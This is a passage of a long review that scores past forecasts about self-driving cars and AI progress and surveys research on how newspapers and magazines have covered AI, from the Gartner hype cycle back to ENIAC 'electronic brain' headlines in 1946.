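| "Ordinary people" will use self-driving cars within five years (Sergey Brin, Google) | Computerworld, September 2012 | Yes from 2017 with an employee at the wheel, from 2020 without |
| Up to 75% of cars will drive themselves by 2040 (members of the engineers' society IEEE) | Wired, September 2012 | Not yet due |
| "Complete autonomy" in about two years (Elon Musk, Tesla) | Fortune, December 2015 | Missed |
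| Ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 (the outlet's research service) | Business Insider, 2016 | Depends on the definition |
| Cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions will arrive around 2075 (Steven Shladover, University of California) | Scientific American, June 2016 | Not yet due |

Business Insider's figure included any car that could steer, accelerate and brake with "limited or no driver interaction". That definition covers cars that keep themselves in lane while the owner watches the road, and millions of those were on sale by 2020. Most readers of the headline probably imagined cars with no driver. By that measure the figure looks like the worst miss, because Waymo, as Google's project was by then called, had only a few hundred cars in 2020.

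A scorer can tell a late forecast from a wrong one by changing only the date and checking whether the forecast would then be right. Brin's forecast was late at worst. If he had said eight years instead of five, he would have been fully right, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. A later date would not yet make Musk's forecast right, because he was talking about cars that people own and use everywhere, and at the end of 2025 Tesla still told its customers to supervise theirs.

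Forecasters are also too quick to call their own forecasts "late". *We Have Never Been Digital* gives the example of the cashless society, which remained a futuristic and exciting idea for decades without arriving. Until the predicted event happens, nobody knows whether the forecast is late or wrong, so "unfulfilled" is more accurate.

That is true of the claim that driverless cars would be common. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Uber's customers took about 3.5 billion trips in the third quarter of 2025, and at its current rate Waymo gives about 0.2% as many in a quarter. Waymo also operates only in certain cities. California barred its cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were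 holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Forecasts about safety have proved more accurate than those about timing. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This supports the forecasters' claim that a computer could drive more safely than a person, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. But they were wrong about how quickly driverless cars would spread from city to city, and most of them expected to sell cars rather than taxi rides.

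Some magazine writers doubted the dates at the time. MIT Technology Review ran Will Knight's "Driverless Cars Are Further Away Than You Think" in October 2013. Shladover, who had worked on automated driving for decades, expected vehicles with restricted routes or speeds much sooner than cars that could go anywhere. His date of 2075 for cars that could go anywhere may turn out to be far too late, but his distinction describes the present service well.

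### Gary Marcus and the wall

Sceptics have made forecasts about AI for as long as enthusiasts have. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982), an essay that Technology Review reprinted the following year, argued against the common belief that computers would never think. Recent sceptics have mostly made a narrower claim, that a particular method is nearing its limits.

The best-known example is "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022. Supporters of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, expected the networks to keep improving as companies made them bigger. Marcus thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research in which larger models had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He concluded that deep learning suited jobs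 where rough results were good enough, and that reliable AI would need to combine it with symbolic methods, in which programs follow explicit rules like those of algebra.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. The forecast was too optimistic, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

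Marcus's claim about diminishing returns failed quickly. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 57% for the previous model. These problems require reasoning, one of the abilities he had said would lag. Marcus replied in 2024 that the underlying faults remained, since models still invented facts and made unpredictable reasoning errors. He was right about those faults, but a reader who believed the headline in 2022 would not have expected GPT-4.

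His claim about symbolic methods is harder to score. In July 2025 Marcus argued that the newest models had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run ordinary computer programs. By the same reasoning, he could count the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as partial support. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's AI model, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by explicit rules, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). But Lean only checked the argument, and much of the work of finding it was done by a neural network, the kind of system Marcus had said was hitting a wall.

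Marcus also made forecasts that are much easier to check. In May 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029, which Musk did not accept. One was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer could verify. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents did this in 24 days for a proof of about 15,000 pages. Marcus could still argue that one proof does not meet the "arbitrary" condition, but this forecast is close to failing with three years to go. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the sales figures for humanoid robots support his forecast on that task.

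### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported within days that progress in AI was slowing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

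Windows Central's *Bill Gates predicts "we will all have an AI agent"* reports two replies from the industry. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, saw no evidence that the scaling laws had begun to stop progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "There is no wall."

The reporting was sound. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, received a lukewarm response, and withdrew it from software developers within months. But as forecasts, the stories misled readers who assumed that pre-training was all there was to AI. Five weeks after the reports, OpenAI announced o3, a model that had learned by trial and error to work through problems at length before answering. It scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, where the company's ordinary model had scored 5%. Reuters had described this approach in the same article as the new path that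 companies were trying, so a reader who got past the headline would have been better informed than one who read only Altman's denial.

Gates had been too sceptical a year earlier. In October 2023 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were reasons to think the GPT models had reached a plateau. In his letter of January 2026 he said he believed AI would not plateau before it exceeded human abilities.

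### The New Yorker in August 2025

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes for The New Yorker, published "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" on 12 August 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 five days earlier, and many users were disappointed. Newport argued that bigger models no longer brought large gains and that companies were now refining the models they had, which he compared to souping up a car. He interviewed Marcus and other critics. If they were right, he wrote, AI would advance steadily but gradually over the next few years, many people would use it in limited ways, and programming and academia would change dramatically, but the job market as a whole might escape massive disruption.

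The forecast about the pace of progress has already failed. One measure is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to two of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Models often improve quickly on a test once companies begin working on it, so the score alone might not be conclusive. That doubt doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to resolve for 167 years, because nobody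 could have prepared a model by showing it the answer.

Newport's critics also underestimated sales. The commentator Ed Zitron valued the market at $50 billion rather than $1 trillion, and Marcus said it might reach $100 billion. By late November 2026, OpenAI alone had revenue of about $50 billion a year at its current rate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

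Other parts of the article still look accurate. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% used it every day, which fits Newport's description of its use as "limited". Mathematicians, at least, would agree that academia has changed dramatically. It is too early to judge his forecast about jobs. Newport returned to the subject in December 2025 with an article on why AI had not transformed people's lives that year. He focused on agents, programs meant to carry out whole tasks unaided, which had fallen short of their makers' promises for the year.

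### Reliability in real work

The sceptical claim about reliability has held up best. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had staff grade the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

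Marcus's remark about rough results would fit in that report. But the standard is demanding, and two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In 2022 the best models could not have attempted most of these tasks.

AI probably did better on the proof than on the office work because a computer can check a proof. A model can try thousands of times to write a line of Lean and keep what the computer confirms is correct. No program can check whether a research memo has found the right point. Driverless cars have a similar difficulty at a construction closure, where there is no list of correct responses to check against. A forecaster in 2022 who had asked which jobs a machine could check automatically might have predicted both the proof and the mediocre memo, although this is easy to see only in hindsight.

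### The journalist or the expert

Darrach probably made the worst error in the Life article by printing a quotation that its supposed speaker rejected. He was also selective about whom he believed. He mentioned doubters but described most of them as engineers "preoccupied with the mechanical operations" of computers. He could have cited better-known doubters, such as John Pierce of Bell Labs. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person, and Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. The people Darrach met may often have said "Give us 15 years," but that was a minority view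 in the field.

Later writers added further errors. Life reported Minsky as saying that if we were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Heritage, quotes him as saying that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", which adds a deadline. The same article has Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, promising machines capable of any work that a man can do. Muehlhauser traced that sentence to 1960 and found that Simon went on to list work in which people would keep their advantage, including service jobs and controlling machinery on rough ground. Simon was still wrong about what machines would be able to do, but he was not predicting that nobody would have a job.

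Experts made the errors about driverless cars, and journalists passed them on. Brin and Musk ran the companies concerned, and Computerworld and Fortune quoted them accurately. Gates and Marcus wrote their own articles, but both headlines were bolder than the text. The slowdown reports had accurate sources, but their headlines were too broad. Newport is harder to classify because he is both a journalist and a computer scientist, and most of the experts he interviewed were already known as critics of the industry.

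Stated probabilities would have shown how confident each forecaster claimed to be, though they would not have corrected a false quotation or widened anyone's choice of experts. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Life had printed a 90% chance of a human-level machine by the end of 1978, its score would have been 0.81. A 10% chance would have scored 0.01, and the forecast would look sensible today. A question such as Newport's title can't be scored, because it can't be wrong.

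Researchers of Minsky's time could make forecasts of this kind. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his penalty could be as low as about 0.25, and his readers knew he wasn't certain. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, was far less precise in 1977, when he said that it would take "five to 500 years". That range was almost certain to contain the answer, but it was too wide to be useful for planning.

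Betting odds imply a probability. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose ten tasks for a bet on AI, including writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. A panel of judges will decide the result.

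## Which technologies get covered, and why

Editors choose a subject before anyone writes a forecast about it. MIT Technology Review's early lists left out the smartphone, so they gave readers no forecast about it. Researchers study such choices through content analysis, the systematic coding of a defined set of articles for their subjects, sources, tone or claims, but they have seldom applied it to magazines. Most of the large studies cover newspapers, broadcasts and websites, so their results apply to magazines only by analogy.

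### Thinking machines in two science magazines

The fullest study of magazines, *Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2020), examines how Scientific American and New Scientist presented AI between 1950 and 1975. Natale and Ballatore chose these two after a trial search for articles containing the words "computer", "cybernetics" and "intelligence". They rejected Popular Mechanics and Communications of the ACM, a periodical for computing professionals, because they found too little on AI in either.

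The researchers used Scientific American's index to find 1,240 articles on AI and related subjects such as cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. For New Scientist, they went through every issue from the first, in 1956, to 1975 and found about 600. They then chose about 100 highly relevant articles from each magazine, read them closely and identified three patterns that recurred in both.

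Writers borrowed words and ideas from biology and psychology to describe machines. In 1950 W. Grey Walter suggested in Scientific American that the engineers who designed the great computers had copied their own brains without realising it. Five years later the mathematician John Kemeny wrote there that there was "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine". In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese robot has real feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch. Natale and Ballatore argue that a borrowed word keeps its old associations. A reader who learns that a robot has "feeling" may expect it to have emotions as well as a sense of touch.

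Writers also treated the machines' shortcomings as problems that researchers would soon solve. Donald Michie, who directed research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, conceded in 1972 that no single technique would work magic, but he thought that better ways of representing chess knowledge could have great consequences. A 1960 New Scientist item held out hope that cybernetics would help cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system. In the magazine's 1964 series on the world in 1984, William Glanville forecast that a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities, and that such control would "without doubt, be in operation within twenty years".

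Glanville was right, if "control" means setting the traffic lights. Toronto began running its signals from a central computer in 1963, and by 1984 London and many other cities did the same. His accuracy doesn't refute Natale and Ballatore, who deliberately ignore whether a claim came true. They call the thinking machine a "myth", meaning a widely shared belief that affects what people do, whether or not it is correct. But his accuracy does limit the use of their study as evidence of hype, because the same pattern fits both Glanville, who directed Britain's Road Research Laboratory and had good reasons for his forecast, and the writer on cancer, who had little more than a metaphor.

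The third pattern was controversy. Sceptics wrote for the same magazines as enthusiasts, even in the hopeful years around 1960. Louis Ridenour calculated in Scientific American in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. In 1973 New Scientist reported from a conference that a computer able to beat an international chess master was still a long way off, but one did so five years later. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes sustained interest in AI, because an open question attracts more attention than a settled one. They compare AI with parapsychology, in which the dispute between believers and doubters keeps both sides engaged.

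The paper gives good evidence that people doubted AI from the start, not only after the disappointments of the 1970s. Its evidence that these doubts increased attention is much weaker. To show that they did, someone would have to compare disputed technologies with undisputed ones and find that magazines returned to the disputed ones more often.

The design has other limits. Natale and Ballatore chose two magazines that had plenty of material on AI, so their sample can't show what share of popular-science coverage AI received, or how a hobbyist magazine treated it. They also don't report how many of the 200 or so articles fit each pattern, so a reader can't tell whether "real feeling" was a typical headline or an unusually silly one. *Imagining the thinking machine* acknowledges that nobody can precisely identify the two magazines' readers over 25 years. Research from the period suggests that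 Scientific American's readers were mostly experts, but the study includes no independent measure of what either magazine's readers believed. Many of the writers were scientists, which is relevant to whether scientists resisted or encouraged the image of the thinking machine.

### Later counts, mostly of newspapers and broadcasts

Pew Research Center's *When Technology Makes Headlines* (2010) covers technology in general. Its staff coded 437 stories from the lead sections of 52 American newspapers, websites, and television and radio programmes between June 2009 and June 2010. They left out specialist publications, including technology magazines. Technology made up less than 1.6% of those outlets' coverage.

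Apple was the main subject of 15.1% of the technology stories, Google of 11.4% and Microsoft of only 3%. These shares had little to do with company size. Microsoft's annual revenue was more than twice Google's at the time, and Twitter, which had hardly any revenue, got 7.1%. The most covered story of the year was the danger of texting while driving, at 8.5%, more than five times the share of the government's broadband plan.

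Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied AI coverage in one newspaper, The New York Times. From more than three million articles published since 1986, they extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to rate each one. Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that raised a fear of losing control of the machines more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. That trend is based on only 231 mentions of the fear in thirty years, and a mention counted if just one worker identified it.

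J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six UK outlets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that nearly 60% of the articles concerned new products, announcements and other initiatives from industry. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. One of the six outlets was a magazine, the UK edition of Wired (Wolfson College, *Making Robots Public*, 2019), but the published headline figures combine it with the BBC and the newspapers.

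The best recent analysis is *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026). Three trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, and recorded 40 features of each. This sample has no magazines either. The analysis is especially useful because the coders noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. Earlier counts of "industry sources" missed people such as a university researcher describing her own invention, who has a stake but doesn't work for a company.

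Two other counts are larger or more recent but less detailed. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) covers 498 manually coded Danish articles about AI in companies.

| Study | What was rated | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Themes in technology stories, 2009–10 | 30% | 27% |
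| Fast and Horvitz | Outlook of articles on AI, 1986–2016 | Two to three times the unfavourable share | |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Balance of benefits and costs, 2021–22 | 46% | 37% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Tone of headlines, 2024–25 | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| Constructive Institute | Tone of articles, 2025 | 47% | At most 21% |

Favourable coverage is more common than unfavourable coverage in every row, though only slightly in Pew's. The rows do not form a trend, because each team measured something different. Short headlines often have no tone, which probably explains why more than three quarters of the headlines in the fourth row were neutral.

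### How a subject reaches the page

Many technology stories begin with an announcement. The products in the British articles on AI ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Brennen linked this coverage to cuts in specialist reporting, which leave fewer journalists able to judge a company's claims. Universities issue announcements too, and Funk, who scored the MIT Technology Review lists, argued in a 2019 essay that their press offices often exaggerate research papers and imply that a product is close when the researchers expect it to take years or decades. He gave no count of such cases, so his claim has weaker support than Brennen's.

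A launch gives editors a date, a photograph and a reason to print the story that week. Four storylines about Apple (the iPhone, the iPad, the App Store and Steve Jobs) made up 14% of the technology stories in Pew's sample, which Pew's researchers attributed partly to the company's "flashy press events". Newspapers were less influenced than other outlets, and the iPhone accounted for only 1% of the technology stories on their front pages, compared with 6.4% in the whole sample. The British outlets regularly covered conferences and promotional events. Magazines do too, and Scientific American ran a special report on the CES trade show in 2008.

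Companies also decide which journalists get interviews and early access to products. One review in Pew's sample, published on USA Today's website on 23 June 2010, praised the iPhone 4 the day before it went on sale, so the reviewer must have had one in advance. Early access is useful to readers, but a reviewer who wants the next phone early has a reason to criticize the current one less.

Vicsek and colleagues provide the best figures on how coverage varies with the sources quoted. When everyone quoted had a stake in the product, 37 of 52 articles (71%) dwelt mainly on benefits, compared with 5 of 41 (12%) when nobody quoted had a stake. Articles that quoted both kinds of source fell in between, at 46%. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because a journalist who sets out to describe a new tool will naturally call its inventor, while one investigating a scandal will call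 someone else. Journalists could also be critical when they quoted only people with a stake, as 38% of such articles in The New York Times stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

Reliance on a few experts narrows the choice further. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles, while only eight of the 208 American ones quoted activists. Funk suspected that MIT Technology Review had listened too much to university scientists. When the same few people supply forecasts to many publications, readers may mistake one opinion repeated in dozens of articles for wide agreement.

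Subjects then compete for the cover, and each issue has only one main story to sell. Zoglin (2025), who spent more than 25 years at Time, writes in *Smoke, Mirrors, and Time Magazine Covers* that the magazine has grown thinner and now appears every two weeks, but that its February 2025 cover showing Musk at the president's desk still set off a lot of speculation. That December, the magazine named the "Architects of AI" its person of the year. One of the two covers shows eight technology leaders sitting on a beam high above a city (Nitzberg, 2025, *Time Magazine puts AI leaders on 'person of the year' cover*).

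A cover of this kind needs a recognisable face, so it favours company founders over components such as memory chips. Faces are common inside publications too. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI articles in six German print publications and found that people were more prominent than robots.

The evidence on advertising is the weakest. Funk noted that companies now spend more on sponsored articles, which look like independent journalism, than on banner advertisements. He also thought that writers who are judged by page views make their stories more positive to attract readers. Both claims concern the web, and neither shows how often advertisers in printed magazines received more favorable coverage. Someone could test this by comparing reviews of products from companies that did and did not advertise in the same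 issue.

Promoters only partly control which technologies get covered. The texting story grew without a company launch event, out of safety research, proposed bans in 23 states and a New York Times series that won a Pulitzer Prize.

### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known account of what happens to a technology after it attracts attention is the hype cycle, which the consulting company Gartner introduced in 1995, as *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) recounts. It is a curve that plots people's expectations of a technology against time. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) lists its five stages:

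1. The technology trigger: a new technology gains notice, often through the media or promotion.
2. The peak of inflated expectations: people expect far more than it can yet do.
3. The trough of disillusionment: it disappoints them and interest falls.
4. The slope of enlightenment: users gradually learn what it is good for.
5. The plateau of productivity: its benefits are clear and mainstream adoption takes off.

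Gartner publishes about 100 of these charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018). Gartner offers them to clients as a way to separate hype from commercially viable technology.

*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) traces the hype cycle to two curves. The first is a bell curve of excitement, which rises as expectations become exaggerated and then falls. The second is an S-curve of technical maturity, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The hype cycle is roughly the sum of the two. That sum dips only while excitement falls faster than maturity rises, so even on the model's own assumptions, the familiar peak, trough and recovery is only one of several possible outcomes. There is no trough if a technology improves quickly while people are still excited about it, and no recovery if it never matures.

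Tests of the model have produced conflicting results. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) says earlier researchers were "scarcely successful" in verifying it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* reports a more favourable 2020 analysis by Jari Kaivo-Oja, in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages.

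Others found that few technologies complete Gartner's hype cycle. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the firm's yearly charts of emerging technologies and found more than 200 entries. Over 50 had appeared for only one year, and very few had moved along the curve from one end to the other. In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

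Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of data. Gartner's analysts place each technology on a curve that already has a peak and a trough, so a study that takes its stages from their charts partly tests the analysts' consistency. Counts of articles, sales or searches are better evidence because they could follow a different curve. The model also sets no length for any stage, so a technology that has been disappointing for twenty years can still be described as "in the trough".

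Coverage of AI does not fit a single cycle. Vicsek and colleagues counted AI articles from 2010 to 2024 in the three newspapers they studied. The number climbed from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Anyone who took the decline for the cycle's trough would have expected a gentle slope next. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025 and found several further peaks in that time.

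Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, object to the idea of rise and fall. They accept that funding for AI collapsed and recovered, but they found both doubt and hope in good years and bad. They mention virtual reality, which was fashionable in the 1990s, came to be seen as a failure and then returned, and 3D cinema, which studios have launched and abandoned several times.

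The hype cycle could become a self-fulfilling forecast. Steinert and Leifer describe its strong influence on the technology strategy and investments of large companies. If enough executives stop spending on a technology because a chart shows it heading for the trough, their cuts may cause the decline.

### Critical coverage and borrowed claims

The Reuters Institute reviewed several studies and described coverage of AI as generally positive, "even uncritical". The American articles of 2021 and 2022 do not fit that description well. Most used neither grand language about a revolution nor language of disappointment, though disappointment was more common. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings. The Wall Street Journal, the most favourable of the three newspapers, ran a headline saying that hype about AI "doesn't always match reality".

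Critical coverage can also be inaccurate. Some of the articles in the sample, which ends in June 2022, advised readers to expect small, gradual improvements. ChatGPT appeared five months after the sample ends. Gary Marcus's essay on deep learning hitting a wall also came out in the twelve months to June 2022.

Newspapers abroad were also less enthusiastic than their critics assumed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examines coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The coverage showed fascination with ChatGPT but also conflict and uncertainty, including comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that metaphors giving the software a human-like mind, like the borrowed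 analogies of the 1950s, were present but not dominant in 18,032 English-language articles from 2022 to 2024.

Magalhães still thought the three newspapers had served the interests of big technology companies. They debated where AI would lead but treated its arrival as inevitable, and gave little space to people who wanted to resist it.

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts the promoters' picture of a technology but responds with alarm instead of hope. For example, a company announces that its product will transform society, and a critic agrees but calls the transformation terrible. Readers of both come away believing that the product is enormously powerful, which is what the company wanted. Vinsel also complained that such worries distract from duller problems that people already have.

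Around 2016, journalists warned that self-driving lorries would soon put millions of American drivers out of work. The warnings sounded hostile to the industry, but they relied on the industry's timetable, which was wrong. Critics would have been more useful if they had asked whether the lorries could cope with snow and roadworks.

Counts of positive and negative articles can't show whether critics are repeating promoters' claims, because they combine judgements of whether a technology is good with judgements of whether it works. An article about an unstoppable superintelligence and one about a chatbot that can't do arithmetic are both negative, but only the first repeats a promoter's claim. Fast and Horvitz coded the two kinds of criticism separately in thirty years of New York Times coverage. Complaints that AI was making too little progress became less common, while the fear of losing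 control became more common, which is the direction that worried Vinsel. Six years later the balance was different, at least in the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied. Shortcomings were the most frequent complaint, and of the 208 articles, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence and five mentioned mass job losses.

Vinsel explains how alarm can spread a claim, but his argument doesn't show whether the claim is true. Promoters are sometimes right about what a technology will be able to do, as AI's progress since 2022 has shown. Time credited its chosen architects of AI with "wowing and worrying humanity", and readers could reasonably have been both impressed and worried.

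## Electronic-brain headlines and public beliefs about computers, 1946 to 1991

In February 1946, American newspapers reported on ENIAC, the Army's new 30-ton calculating machine, and many called it a brain. In surveys from 1963 onwards, researchers found that some people regarded computers as awesome thinking machines. C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, argued that the headlines were a major cause of this belief. Hers is one of the few attempts to connect early coverage of computers with what the public thought, though she has much better evidence about the headlines than about the public.

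### What the Army announced

In a press release prepared on 30 January, the War Department (1946) called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" and said it was 1,000 times faster than the best previous general-purpose calculator. It added that the machine could not "do creative thinking" and that mathematicians and engineers would be needed "more than ever" to analyse each problem and set up the calculation. A second release, *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), explained the machine's "memory" and included a similar denial, and neither release used the word "brain".

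The department's boldest forecast was that machines like ENIAC would make accurate long-range weather predictions possible and work out the weather at any spot in an area almost instantly, given the conditions at the area's edges. Meteorologists did use ENIAC for the first computer weather forecasts in 1950, but each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce. Accurate day-by-day forecasts still reach no further than about two weeks, because small measurement errors keep growing.

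Reporters saw ENIAC at work in Philadelphia. Arthur Burks, one of its engineers, told them he was going to add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. ENIAC finished before they had looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, while the shell would have taken 30 seconds to land. A person with a desk calculator needed three days for the same job. According to Martin, the organisers wanted the demonstration to answer scientists who thought ENIAC was a waste of money and to win public funds for its successor, EDVAC.

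Martin dates the press conference to Saturday 14 February 1946, but that day was a Thursday. *ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer)* dates the press conference to 1 February and the formal dedication to 15 February. The earlier date fits the release and would have given reporters two weeks to write their stories. Technical.ly Philly's *ENIAC* (2011) confirms that the public first heard of the machine on Friday 15 February.

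### What newspapers and magazines printed

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, coded the nouns, adjectives and verbs in the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Recurring nouns presented the machine as a brain, robot, human, calculator or computer, and other words described it as fast, intelligent, infallible or conscious. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced that a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" at the university "Thinks Faster than Einstein". The Philadelphia Record told children to tear up their books because ENIAC was going to "End Math".

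Martin does not report how many headlines fell into each category. Of the 36 ENIAC headlines she reprints as examples, nine call it a brain. She lists another eleven as calling it a calculator or computer, though she thought some of these were exaggerated too. Her examples may not be typical of the 48 articles. The articles may not be typical of the press either, because they came from the papers of a patent lawsuit over ENIAC, which included the personal files of its co-inventor John Mauchly. Martin assumed that the articles were representative.

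Headline writers probably added the word "brain" to many of the stories. The Associated Press story, transcribed in *ENIAC 75* (2021), calls ENIAC a "30-ton monster" but never a brain, and compares it at length with the abacus "still in use by some Chinese laundrymen". One of Martin's headlines reads "New 30-Ton Electronic 'Brain' is Unveiled" and also mentions the "Laundryman's Abacus Principle". The editor who wrote it had almost certainly read the agency's story and added the word "brain".

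Some articles were more careful than their headlines. The New York Journal-American printed the Army's warning that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking under the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours". The story transcribed in The Pittsburgh Press' *ENIAC dedicated (2-15-46)* (1946) promised "exact, long-range weather predictions", but also noted that ENIAC could not predict when the US budget would be balanced and was not practical for "Junior's homework".

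Magazines varied at least as much. In June 1946 Popular Mechanics used the headline "It Thinks With Electrons", and Mechanix Illustrated laid a picture of ENIAC over one of a human brain. Popular Science's April headline, "Lightning Strikes Mathematics", was less fanciful. Its writer correctly forecast that "today's equation may be tomorrow's rocket ship", as engineers were soon using computers to design rockets and calculate their paths. Scientific American's June headline was "Electronic Calculator: uses 18,000 tubes to solve complex problems".

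Time mixed the two styles in one article. It introduced ENIAC as "the latest and greatest mechanical brain", then explained under the subheading "No Mystery" that the machine only added, subtracted, multiplied and divided very quickly. "Latest" implies that there had been earlier mechanical brains, but Martin's data can't show how common the term already was, because her collection begins with ENIAC.

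Martin names only Scientific American's article and one in the British journal Nature as straightforward and unsensational. That seems too strict, since The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" on its front page. She also mentions eleven periodicals but doesn't say which supplied the five journal articles in her data, so her study is good evidence about newspapers but offers only examples for magazines.

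### What the surveys asked

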